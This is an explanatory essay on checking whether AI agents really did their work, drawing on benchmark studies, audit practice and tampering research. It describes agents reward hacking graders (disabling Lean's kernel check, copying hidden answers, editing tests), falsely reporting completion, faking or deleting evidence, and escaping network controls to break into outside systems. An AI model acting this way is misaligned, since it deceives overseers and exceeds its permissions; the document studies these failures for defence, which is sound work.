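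In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the network controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The controls limited which services the agents could reach, but Houlamy and colleagues point out that the agents got around them by misusing a permitted service.

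Such weaknesses are common in benchmarks, the standard task collections that developers use to compare models. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws and introduces BenchJack, which directs coding agents to search benchmarks for them. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving the tasks. After a round of repairs, it still found working exploits in two of them, including Terminal-Bench. The researchers blame design choices, such as letting the agent share an environment with the grader, and conclude that these benchmarks need a redesign.

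Moving the tests to a clean environment does not fully prevent reward hacking. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and others, who put the grader in a separate container (an isolated software environment) from the one where the agent had worked and hardened it repeatedly. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. The grading container both ran the agent's code and computed the verdict.

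### How SplitBench separates the work, the test run and the answers

SplitBench, a system built by Houlamy and colleagues, has the agent work in one environment, runs its code in another, and keeps the expected answers outside both. In one example task, the agent has to extend a small programming language so that it can pick out every second character of a text. For "abcdef", the new feature should return "ace". An agent that had seen the test could make the program return "ace" for that input without building the feature.

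SplitBench grades the task as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which contains the public task but no expected answers. It can try out its code there as often as it likes, and none of those trials counts.
2. When the agent finishes, its environment stops. SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed within the directories meant for its work. In this task, the agent's changes to the test files stay behind, along with anything it altered elsewhere on the machine.
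3. SplitBench puts the collected files on a fresh copy of the original environment, with no network access.
4. A trusted component called the Oracle, which holds the answers, sends in only the input. Here, that means the instruction to take every second character of "abcdef".
5. A small program called the adapter runs the agent's code on the input and returns whatever comes out, without judging it.
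6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and is not too large, so that malformed output can't break the grader.
7. The Oracle compares the returned value with "ace". The attempt passes only if every check succeeds.

After each test, or group of tests that belong together, SplitBench destroys the environment that ran the code. The next test or group gets a new one, so nothing can carry over.

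The design assumes that the agent's code may take over everything in the second environment, including the adapter. The code could then report that all the tests had passed, but this would have no effect because the Oracle checks only the values. To forge a value, the code would have to return "ace" for an input it had never seen. With enough varied tests, the easiest way to do that is to build the feature. If a test uses random inputs, SplitBench generates them from a secret number, so an agent can't prepare the answers in advance even if it has read all the grading code.

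Some tasks can be graded without running the agent's code. In one, the agent has to find the winning moves from a picture of a chessboard and write them to a file. The Oracle only reads the file and compares the moves with the expected ones.

### SplitBench on ordinary attempts and deliberate attacks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, which consists of long software engineering tasks. They succeeded with 180. Fourteen of the other 22 didn't fit the design, for example because the agent had to leave a service running or because the test measured speed.

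AI agents did the conversions at a median cost of about $10 per task, and a second agent reviewed each one. The reviewers found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67. Writing a sound grader is evidently error-prone, and a team that lets an agent write its own acceptance tests should expect similar mistakes.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the converted tasks in the normal way, the original grader and SplitBench's grader agreed on the resulting files in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files to fit its own code or had added tests that did not compile. The original grader used the agent's test files, while SplitBench used the official ones. In five more, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed. In the last, the result depended on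 the order in which parts of the program ran.

The high agreement also suggests that these two models, when working normally, rarely interfered with the grading in a way that changed the verdict. To find out what happens when an agent tries to cheat, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass without solving the task. With only a description of SplitBench's design, it completed 139 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 84% of them. With access to all the grading code but not the expected answers, it completed 168, and SplitBench rejected 126 (75%). The 42 that passed did so for the following reasons:

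| Reason for the pass | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 33 |
| A faked implementation | 3 |
| Answers that were already public | 5 |
| A mistake in the conversion | 1 |
| A flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

Most of these passes are therefore better evidence about the tests than about the separation. In one task, the agent had to count the units of text in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test accepted any file that contained the right number, whatever else was in it, so an attempt could pass without counting anything. Across both sets of attacks, Houlamy and colleagues found such weak tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks. SplitBench has these weaknesses because it kept the original tests.

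The faked implementations reveal a limit of the design. One task was to add statistical functions to a software library, but the agent's code passed the calls to another library that already had them. The Oracle received correct values and could not determine where they came from. SplitBench keeps a trusted record of the requests between the agent and its underlying model, which people can search for forbidden routes, but this record does not affect the verdict.

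The conversion mistake was a comment in the chess task's grading code that gave the expected answer, and the attacker read it.

These results don't show that SplitBench is secure against every attack. The attacker made one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. Its instructions ruled out escaping from the container or attacking the network controls, because the model's safeguards had otherwise stopped it. An agent that escaped from the container could defeat the separation, and agents in the July incident did escape from one through a publicly known flaw in the operating system. Also, 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the original test program's report of whether existing features work. An agent's code could forge that report, although it would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

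Houlamy and colleagues also prepared 429 attacks while converting the tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is good evidence that those graders are weak. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is less informative because a converted task could enter the study only if it rejected every attack prepared for it.

### Bad work that passes a separate grader

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) traced how cheating runs had obtained their scores. They describe a sound evaluation in terms of seven "integrity dimensions". Six concern the evaluation's structure, such as which information the agent can reach and which of the agent's files can affect the grading, and software can check these against a formal model. The seventh, semantic adequacy, is whether passing the evaluation amounts to doing the intended task. Deciding this requires judgement, so BenchShield records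 the question but can't settle it automatically.

They then examined what each of six standard isolation methods would have prevented on its own. Running the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure on four of the seven dimensions. None of the methods improved semantic adequacy or fixed "fail-open" handling, in which a grader passes work when something goes wrong.

The crashed tests that counted as passes are a case of fail-open handling and involved no cheating. Moving that grader to another machine would not have prevented this. SplitBench handles the problem with a separate rule. An attempt fails if the environment running the agent's code crashes, times out or returns malformed data, but it gets no verdict if the underlying infrastructure breaks down.

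Two runs on Terminal-Bench 3 show what else a separate grader can miss. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a core program called the kernel checks each proof. The agent submitted files that switched off the kernel's check and replaced the proof with an invalid expression. The grader, which was isolated from the agent and worked as intended, applied the changes, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave the full score of 1.00.

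The agent's submission could change how the grader checked it, so the agent didn't have to break into the grader. Banning the setting the agent used would fix this case, but the agent's files could still affect the check in other ways. Zheng and colleagues argue for a general boundary that determines which of the agent's files may influence the grading. In the shop, the test settings would come from a copy the agent can't edit, even if it may edit everything else in the repository.

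In the other run, the agent had to work out which records in a set of telecom data referred to the same entity. It found the public repository that the task came from, downloaded the hidden answers and saved them in the required format and location. The submission passed all ten tests and also scored 1.00. Another agent got the same score on the same task by matching the records it had been given.

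Comparing the agents' answers with the correct ones cannot distinguish these two runs. Someone would need to know where each agent got its answers, for example by checking a record of what it downloaded. The task's designers could also have kept the answers unpublished or blocked access to the site. SplitBench has the same limitation, since it can't hide answers that are already public.

Whether the copying was reward hacking or corrupt success depends on what the task was for. In a benchmark that measures whether an agent can match records, it is reward hacking, because copying the answers defeats that purpose. For a telecom company that just wanted its records matched, it would be corrupt success, because the result would be right but the company might have forbidden the method.

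Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of the 456 runs in their collection. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the runs were selected from more than 31,000 public ones and include cheating that someone deliberately elicited. If all the other runs were honest, the cheating runs in the collection would make up about 1% of the total. The collection is more useful for studying how cheating happens. Exploits typically appeared partway through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work, so a reviewer who reads only the beginning could easily miss them.

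The shop could grade its bug fix much as SplitBench does, because the fix is a set of files it can copy and run elsewhere. It can't do this with the 1,200 refunds or the 12 machines. Nobody can issue the same refunds again in a fresh environment to test them, and SplitBench can't judge tasks that depend on a trusted record of outside effects. For those claims, the shop must rely on records that the payment processor and the cloud provider made at the time, but it has given the agent administrator rights over its accounts with both.

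## What makes evidence independent of the agent

The shop's owner can check the agent's report against several records, some from the agent itself and others from the payment processor or the cloud provider. The case for relying on records outside the agent's control has three steps:

1. A record supports a claim only if the record is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. An agent that controls a record can make it equally likely in both cases.
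3. A record that the agent controls therefore does nothing to support the agent's claim.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the size of the effect:

*odds after seeing the record* = *odds before* × (*chance of the record if the claim is true* / *chance of the record if it is false*)

Suppose the owner is 80% confident that the agent issued all the refunds, or odds of 4 to 1. The owner then finds a successful refund for every extra charge in the processor's own list. If the list would look like this 99% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 49.5. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to 198 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%.

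Now suppose the owner opens a spreadsheet in which the agent has marked 1,200 charges as refunded. If the agent would have produced the same spreadsheet whether or not it issued the refunds, the ratio is 1 and the owner should stay at 80%. Customer names and reference numbers don't help, because the agent could have added those either way.

### Most false reports may be mistakes

The weakness in this argument is that an agent able to alter a record may never do so, and many false reports look like honest mistakes. The agent that reported "Done" had uploaded its changes to the wrong branch, where anyone could find them. If this was a mistake, the agent had no reason to cover it up, and a record it could have altered was still enough to expose the error.

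The value of an alterable record therefore depends on how often a false report comes with a doctored record. The table continues the example, assuming that a doctored record looks right 99% of the time and that an untouched one still looks right after 2% of mistakes. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

| Share of false reports with a doctored record | Chance that the record looks right when the claim is false | Owner's confidence after seeing a record that looks right |
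|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 88.7% |
| 100% | 99% | 80% |

If doctoring is rare, a record the agent can alter is almost as good as one it can't. But most of the few false reports that pass the check are the more serious kind, in which the agent doctored the record. Doctored records account for about 72% of these reports in the 5% row, because the check catches nearly all the mistakes.

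The real share is unknown because intent is hard to establish, but it isn't zero. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that they documented attempts by agents to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. The share could also grow if developers train agents on the same records used to check them, because training would then reward successful doctoring.

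The objection also applies only to records the agent left alone, such as the raw replies from the processor. Even an honest agent can copy its mistakes into the records it writes. If it misreads "pending" as "succeeded" and then compiles a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet will contain the same error and won't expose it.

How independent the evidence must be therefore depends on the failure the owner is worried about. The raw replies are enough to catch a misread status, even if they sit in a folder the agent could have edited, but catching an agent that hides what it did requires a record it cannot alter.

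### Write, filter and carry

An agent can control a record in three ways, and each suggests a test:

- **Write:** can the agent create, change or delete entries?
- **Filter:** can the agent affect which events enter the record?
- **Carry:** does the record reach the grader through the agent?

An agent that issues refunds causes entries to appear in the processor's list. This is harmless as long as issuing a refund is the only way to produce such an entry. The write test is about entries the agent can produce without doing the work.

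| Record | Write | Filter | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot that the agent took | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dashboard fed by the agent's log lines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build job whose settings the agent can edit | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Processor's list, which the owner looks up | No | No | No |

An agent with a command shell can generate any image, and even a genuine screenshot shows only the page and moment the agent picked. Screenshots are therefore weaker evidence than they seem to people, who associate them with seeing for themselves. They are still useful for catching mistakes. A screenshot of the final page would have exposed the error of the browser agent that logged itself out.

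A dashboard's numbers come from log lines that the agent's own code prints, so they depend on the agent even though it can't redraw the charts and the owner opens the dashboard directly. If that code prints "refund succeeded" as soon as it sends a request, the dashboard will show 1,200 successes while 300 refunds are still waiting for money. If the code prints nothing after an error, the dashboard won't show the failure.

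A build job automatically assembles and tests the code on a separate server whenever someone changes it. The agent may be unable to forge the result directly. But if the job's settings file is in the repository the agent is working on, the agent can edit it so that the job skips a failing test or ignores errors. The server then reports a genuine "passed" even though the job tested very little.

The processor's list passes the carry test only if the owner looks it up with a separate login. If the agent runs the query and pastes in the answer, the list fails, however carefully the processor keeps its records.

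### The forged bank letters

Financial auditors learned about the carry test from failures such as Parmalat and Wirecard. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America said that an account supposedly holding €3.95 billion did not exist. The auditors had a letter confirming the balance, but it was forged, and their request to the bank had reportedly gone out through Parmalat's own post. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines could not be found. Both banks said that the documents naming them were false. In earlier years, Wirecard's auditor had reportedly accepted papers and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

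At both companies, the forgery only required control over what passed between the bank and the auditor, so nobody needed to alter a bank's ledger. An auditor is about as likely to receive a bank letter this way when the money is missing as when it is there.

Auditing standards address this by telling auditors to control the whole exchange. The Australian standard, from the AUASB, requires the auditor to decide what to ask and whom, send the request, and receive the reply directly. The British standard, from the FRC, also bans negative confirmations, which ask for a reply only if the figures are wrong. The auditor would treat silence as agreement, even though an intercepted letter would also get no reply. New Zealand's *ISA (NZ) 505*, from the XRB, suggests relying more on evidence directly from third parties, or on several independent sources that agree, when the risk of error or fraud is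 higher.

The rule can be hard to follow. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, decided to replace its standard partly because of enforcement actions against auditors who had failed to keep control of the process, even though the old standard required them to. The replacement, *AS 2310*, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and has a section on keeping control.

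The equivalent for the shop is to write the query itself, type in the processor's address by hand and log in with an account the agent has never had access to. Clicking a link in the agent's report would let the agent choose where the evidence comes from.

### Grades of evidence

The three tests cover only what the agent can do, but other parties can alter records too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it can withstand. The "operator" here is the organisation that runs the agent, and the "provider" is the company that supplies the service and its logs.

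| Grade | Typical record | Tampering that would still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Edits by the agent or anyone else |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Edits by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a log that outsiders have witnessed | Fabrication by the provider before the record enters the log |
| 3 | Records made inside hardware that can prove which code it ran | A compromise of that hardware |

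The agent has administrator rights over the shop's cloud account, which puts it in the operator's position for any log an administrator can edit. The cloud logs look like grade 1 on this scale, which is enough against an agent that can't alter them but gives no protection against the operator. Whether a log is good evidence about an agent therefore depends on that agent's permissions.

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's weakest-link rule, the evidence for a conclusion gets the lowest grade of any record the conclusion depends on. If the owner's verdict depends on both the processor's list and the agent's own list of which charges were duplicates, the evidence gets the grade of the agent's list. A full audit gets two more grades, one for who controls the auditor and one for how many components, such as the underlying model, the auditor shares with the agent, because shared components tend to cause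 shared errors. The lowest of the three is the overall grade, so an audit that relied on what the agent said about itself would get grade 0 even if a regulator had appointed the auditor.

The reasoning is that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on a mathematical model of all 64 combinations of the three grades, comparing each score with the audit's chance of catching the fault it is most likely to miss. Averaging the grades gave too much credit in 92% of combinations, taking the lowest did so in 27%, and multiplying them did so in 16%, although multiplying gave too little credit more often.

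These figures come from assumed detection rates, so they don't show how many faults a real audit would catch. Even within the model, audits with an overall grade of 1 had anywhere from a 0% to a 52% chance of catching their worst fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and use the lowest only as a summary. The case against averaging is still convincing because it depends on how an attacker would choose a target, not on the exact numbers.

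### Integrity is not coverage

A record can be intact and still not bear on the claim. Ghanem and Al-Bander take their example from Hillier, whose company, Certisyn, checks public web pages for changes by computing a digest, a short code that changes if the content does. Its register covered 3,413 addresses, but Hillier had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases, the download was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the software would read.

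The digest of such a page is correct, but it covers only the first eight megabytes. Someone could sign it, have outsiders witness it and produce it on trusted hardware, which would earn it grade 3. It still would not prove that the whole page was unchanged, even if nobody had tampered with anything.

Hillier also found 298 pages whose digest had changed between visits, and 294 of them were the same length as before. A checker that compared only lengths would have missed those 294 changes, even though it measured the whole page.

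Hillier proposed attaching a statement of scope to every record that matters, and Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted the proposal. The statement specifies whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it left out and why. Without it, the record supports conclusions only about the observations it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep scope separate from the grade because a record can be complete without being tamper-proof, and vice versa.

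The shop could easily make the same error. Suppose the processor returns refunds in batches of 100 and the owner's script reads only the first batch. The data comes directly from the processor, and every refund in that batch succeeded, but the script has not checked the other 1,100.

### Preventing a change or revealing it

"Tamper-proof" can mean either tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. A record is tamper-resistant if a stated party cannot change it. It is tamper-evident if that party may be able to change it, but a later check would detect the change. A log stored in an account that the agent can't enter resists tampering by the agent. If the owner emails a digest of the log to an accountant every night, the log is tamper-evident up to the last email, even if the agent can edit it.

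The difference matters most after an attack, when the owner of a tamper-resistant record still has the answer. If the record is only tamper-evident, the owner learns that someone has changed it, but the original may be gone. The right verdict on the refunds is then "unknown", and someone has to look for another source. The change also goes undetected unless somebody makes the comparison.

Both properties depend on whom they are meant to stop. The cloud provider, or a colleague with the password, can still tamper with the log in the separate account. The emailed digest gives no protection if the agent can also edit the accountant's mailbox. Brömme makes the same point about append-only logs, which allow new entries but not changes to old ones. If such a log sits in the same trust domain as the agent (the set of systems that one set of credentials can change), readers still have to trust whoever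 runs that domain.

Both kinds of protection also begin only once the record exists. Brömme proposes publishing digests of agents' messages, approvals and tool calls on a blockchain, a shared ledger outside the organisation's control. This would show that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that it was true. A compromised system could suppress the real message and publish the digest of a harmless substitute, which every later check would confirm as unaltered. That is a failure of the filter test, and it would happen before any protection against alteration started to work. (Hash chains, which link each entry in a log to the one before, have the same limit.)

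### The theory of corrupted rewards

Researchers met this problem in theory before agents had many records to tamper with. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that learn from a reward signal which may be wrong. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. In each state *s*, the agent sees

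*observed reward* = *C*ₛ(*true reward*)

where *C*ₛ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state.

Their main negative result is that if no form of corruption can be ruled out, no agent can reliably learn what it should do. Each possible world has a mirror world in which the true rewards are reversed and the corruption changes to match, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and a strategy that scores well in one scores badly in the other. Every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst strategy. As in the spreadsheet argument, the agent cannot use an observation that is equally likely in both worlds to work out which one it is in.

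Everitt and colleagues then assumed that at most *q* of the states are corrupt. An agent that could observe each state's reward only from inside that state could still do almost as badly as possible. The robot in the shower, for example, learns about showers only from the sensor that the shower has broken.

The solution is to observe the same thing from several places. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the maximum number of corrupt states. Three sources are enough if one may be corrupt, because the two good ones agree and form a majority, and five are needed if two may be corrupt.

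The theorem assumes that good sources always agree, that the agent can reach all of them, and that it knows the limit *q*. If every source might be wrong in the same way, the original problem returns. The proof is about an agent learning its goal, but the same counting applies to an owner checking a claim. The owner might compare the processor's refund list, the bank statement and replies from a sample of customers. Three sources are enough if at most one is bad, but if a single administrator login can alter two of them, *q* is 2 and three are no longer enough. The limit therefore depends on how many sources one party can corrupt, which the owner can find out only by tracing who can write to each source.

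The majority vote applies when several records each bear on the same fact. The weakest-link rule still applies when a conclusion needs every record, because one bad record then ruins it.

An owner who knows which source the agent controls needs fewer sources than one who doesn't. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a model controlling one source can hide the difference between two situations only if none of the other sources distinguishes them. The proof assumes that the other sources are accurate and that the evaluator rejects any set of readings that no real situation could produce. Suppose the agent controls its own report, and the owner's only other evidence is the total that left the shop's account. At $40 each, 1,200 refunds come to $48,000. If the agent skipped 300 refunds, the owner could tell from the total. If it paid ten customers twice and ten others nothing,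 the total would still be $48,000, and the agent could hide the error in its report.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a training method meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback. In ordinary training, the agent receives feedback on the action it has just taken, and that action may have corrupted the feedback. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks for feedback on another, chosen independently from the same options. If tampering adds ten points to the feedback, it adds them whichever action the agent asks about. Tampering therefore gains no advantage over other actions, and on average training proceeds as if no tampering had occurred.

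The test used a 3D game in which agents collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agents could push. The "approval" methods in the table use ratings of each action's long-term merit.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, not decoupled (two versions) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
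| Decoupled approval (two versions) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Feedback that the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling worked almost as well as feedback the agent couldn't reach, but approval without decoupling had already removed most of the tampering. Uesato and colleagues admit that their main assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an agent could tamper in a way that raises only the rating of tampering. They also used a simulated supervisor whose ratings were accurate. Decoupled approval is a rating of proposed actions, so the shop can't use it to check whether a particular refund went through.

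The tampering detector ended 98% of episodes for an agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A check that catches today's agents may therefore stop working once developers use it in training.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, asked whether someone could detect tampering after an AI system had falsified every measurement. They built four datasets of examples, each with several measurements of the same outcome. One contains stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories, the AI builds a fake bank website, forges the transaction records and emails the auditor a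 link to the site. The auditor's three checks are no better than one if the AI can tamper with all of them.

The detectors could learn from simple cases in which the measurements were known to be right. One method looked for similarities to cases where the measurements disagreed, on the theory that disagreement often means a failed attempt at tampering. On three of the four collections, the best methods beat simple baselines but did not match a detector trained on the true answers. On the fourth, the closest to checking a coding agent's work, the task was to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that passed all their tests, and no method made much progress. The language models were small by today's standards and the examples were artificial, so current detectors might do better.

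Roger and colleagues gave the example of a coding model that tampers with its tests instead of doing the task. This was mostly a concern about future systems at the time, but agents have since done it on ImpossibleBench.

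## Whether a second model reading the transcript is enough

The shop's owner could give the agent's transcript to a second AI model, which researchers call a judge, and ask whether the agent's report is true. Each call is cheap and took about four seconds in Advani's measurements. The judge needs no login for the payment processor or the cloud account, so it can't damage anything there. Most of what it reads is tool output, which is better evidence than the agent's final message.

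A judge can also check claims that nobody thought to write a test for. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, a coding agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. Their judge read the code in the record and found that the user had to click a "Load more" button.

### Judges that trusted the closing message

Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 customer-service runs. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed the task and state its confidence. Advani varied what the judges saw and how they had to read it, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

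| What the judge received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 0.576 |
| The transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.640 |
| The transcript and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the user's requests and the tools' outputs | 0.605 |
| An instruction to go through the transcript turn by turn | 0.590 |
| The full task specification (three judges only) | 0.632 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in every row, and some of the other judges did worse than guessing. The full specification contained requirements that even the agent had not seen. Advani concludes that the judges had enough information but did not use it.

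Confident language seems to have misled the judges. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored failed runs that ended in a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 higher than failed runs that ended in an admission. Part of this gap is reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure, but a judge that had checked the work would have rated both groups as failures. Removing the closing message helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than any other change, although it made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse.

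Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data, and each verdict takes about a millisecond. The classifiers detect wording that is common in false reports, but they can't check whether a refund exists.

Another of Advani's comparisons makes the judges look worse than they were. If people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But 50% of the classifier's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier scored and 45% of those the judge scored. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison, 0.83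 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

The AppWorld collection contained no successful runs, so the classifiers' AUROC of 0.95 there shows only that they could separate agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. An owner can do that by reading the agent's report. The judges' best score on AppWorld was 0.54, but a perfect judge of completion would have rated every run as failed and scored 0.5.

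A classifier also needs training examples from each business. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind brought it back to about 0.8, but the shop would first have to collect them. Rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases, so an agent trained against either could probably learn to get past it.

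### A narrower question and a stronger judge

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, did much better. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each one with the records from before the report, and gives its evidence for each verdict. Yang and colleagues ran it on 419 ordinary work reports and scored it on 2,356 claims from 409 of them. For comparison, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

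| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of flags that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims with the F1 for faithful ones. The faithful claims were easier to classify, which raised the average. FaithDetector's F1 for the unfaithful claims alone was 88.9%.

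This result doesn't contradict Advani's, because the judges assessed different things. Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task was complete, which requires working out what the database should contain at the end. FaithDetector checks whether each statement fits the record, and coding records contain a lot of code, test output and version numbers. GPT-6 Astra is also much newer than any of Advani's judges. Since Advani tested no comparable model, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model alone.

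The scoring also favoured FaithDetector. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that the records could not settle, and the people who determined the right answers read the same records as the judge. The 93% therefore measures the judge's agreement with careful human readers of the transcript. If the transcript left out a failed deployment, the humans and the judge could reach the same wrong answer without lowering the score.

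In one of FaithDetector's false alarms, an agent reported that an installation had created a settings file. The annotators accepted the claim because the record showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. That standard is too strict for a settings file, but it would be right for the shop's 1,200 refunds.

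*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the judge's input matters. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs equally often because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

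Telling Advani's judges to go step by step was not enough to make them reliable. The inserted faults were probably easier to recognise than a real agent's mistakes. Still, counting only the faults a judge catches can overstate its skill, so anyone buying or building a judge should also ask how often it flags good work.

### A second look at the same images

An agent sometimes has all the evidence it needs and still gets the answer wrong. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave robot tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and to Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. They then showed a fresh GPT-6 Astra session the instructions and the last camera images the agent had received before declaring the task done.

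| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge recognised | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True claims that the judge confirmed | 95.4% | 98.7% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

In one task, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that they would topple towards a bell. In its closing message, it mentioned that a domino had fallen but still declared the task done. The judge saw from the same image that the row was broken. The agent and the judge were the same model, so catching the error probably took a fresh look at the result rather than a more capable checker.

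On the full set of tasks, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. If the judge's rates held for all these claims, discarding the ones it rejected would reduce those shares to about 10% and 5%, a large improvement from one extra call.

The real improvement would be smaller, because the judge's figures cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out one task that neither agent had solved and six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as whether the robot had played a tune. The judge rejected many true completions on those six. The figures therefore measure how well a judge assesses evidence it has been given.

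### When the transcript leaves something out

To detect reward hacking, Zheng and colleagues compared transcripts with records from the test infrastructure, such as which files reached the grader and where the score came from. Their system gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of them (96%). In a separate test on 40 runs, a model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones as cheating.

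That gap of 60 percentage points probably exaggerates the value of the extra records. The two tests used different runs, and the first let the system decline to answer. AI judges also did well on clear cases of cheating in the earlier EvilGenie study, and the 96% system uses AI models to interpret some of the records. The result is therefore a reason to give judges better evidence, but we can conclude little from it about replacing them.

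*OpenComputer* (2026) compared automated checks of task completion with human verdicts on 120 runs by agents that operate computer software. A program that read the application's exact state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and an AI judge that read the transcript matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, at 97.3% against 92.2%, but a task has several items and one wrong verdict can change its result. Some runs looked right on screen even though a detail in the application's data was wrong.

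The clearest comparison kept the judge model the same and changed only what it could see. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, had one judge read the transcript and another inspect the systems the agent had acted on. They were looking for harm, such as stolen files, and not for false claims of completion. Of 127 harms, the judges caught:

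| | State judge caught it | State judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcript judge caught it** | 66 | 10 |
| **Transcript judge missed it** | 33 | 18 |

The transcript judge caught 60% of the harms, the state judge 78%, and the two together 86%. Most of the ten harms that only the transcript revealed had left the systems unchanged, for example when an agent obeyed a malicious instruction without lasting effect. A single judge with access to both kinds of evidence did no better than the two separate judges combined. It looked things up less often, perhaps because the transcript already seemed sufficient.

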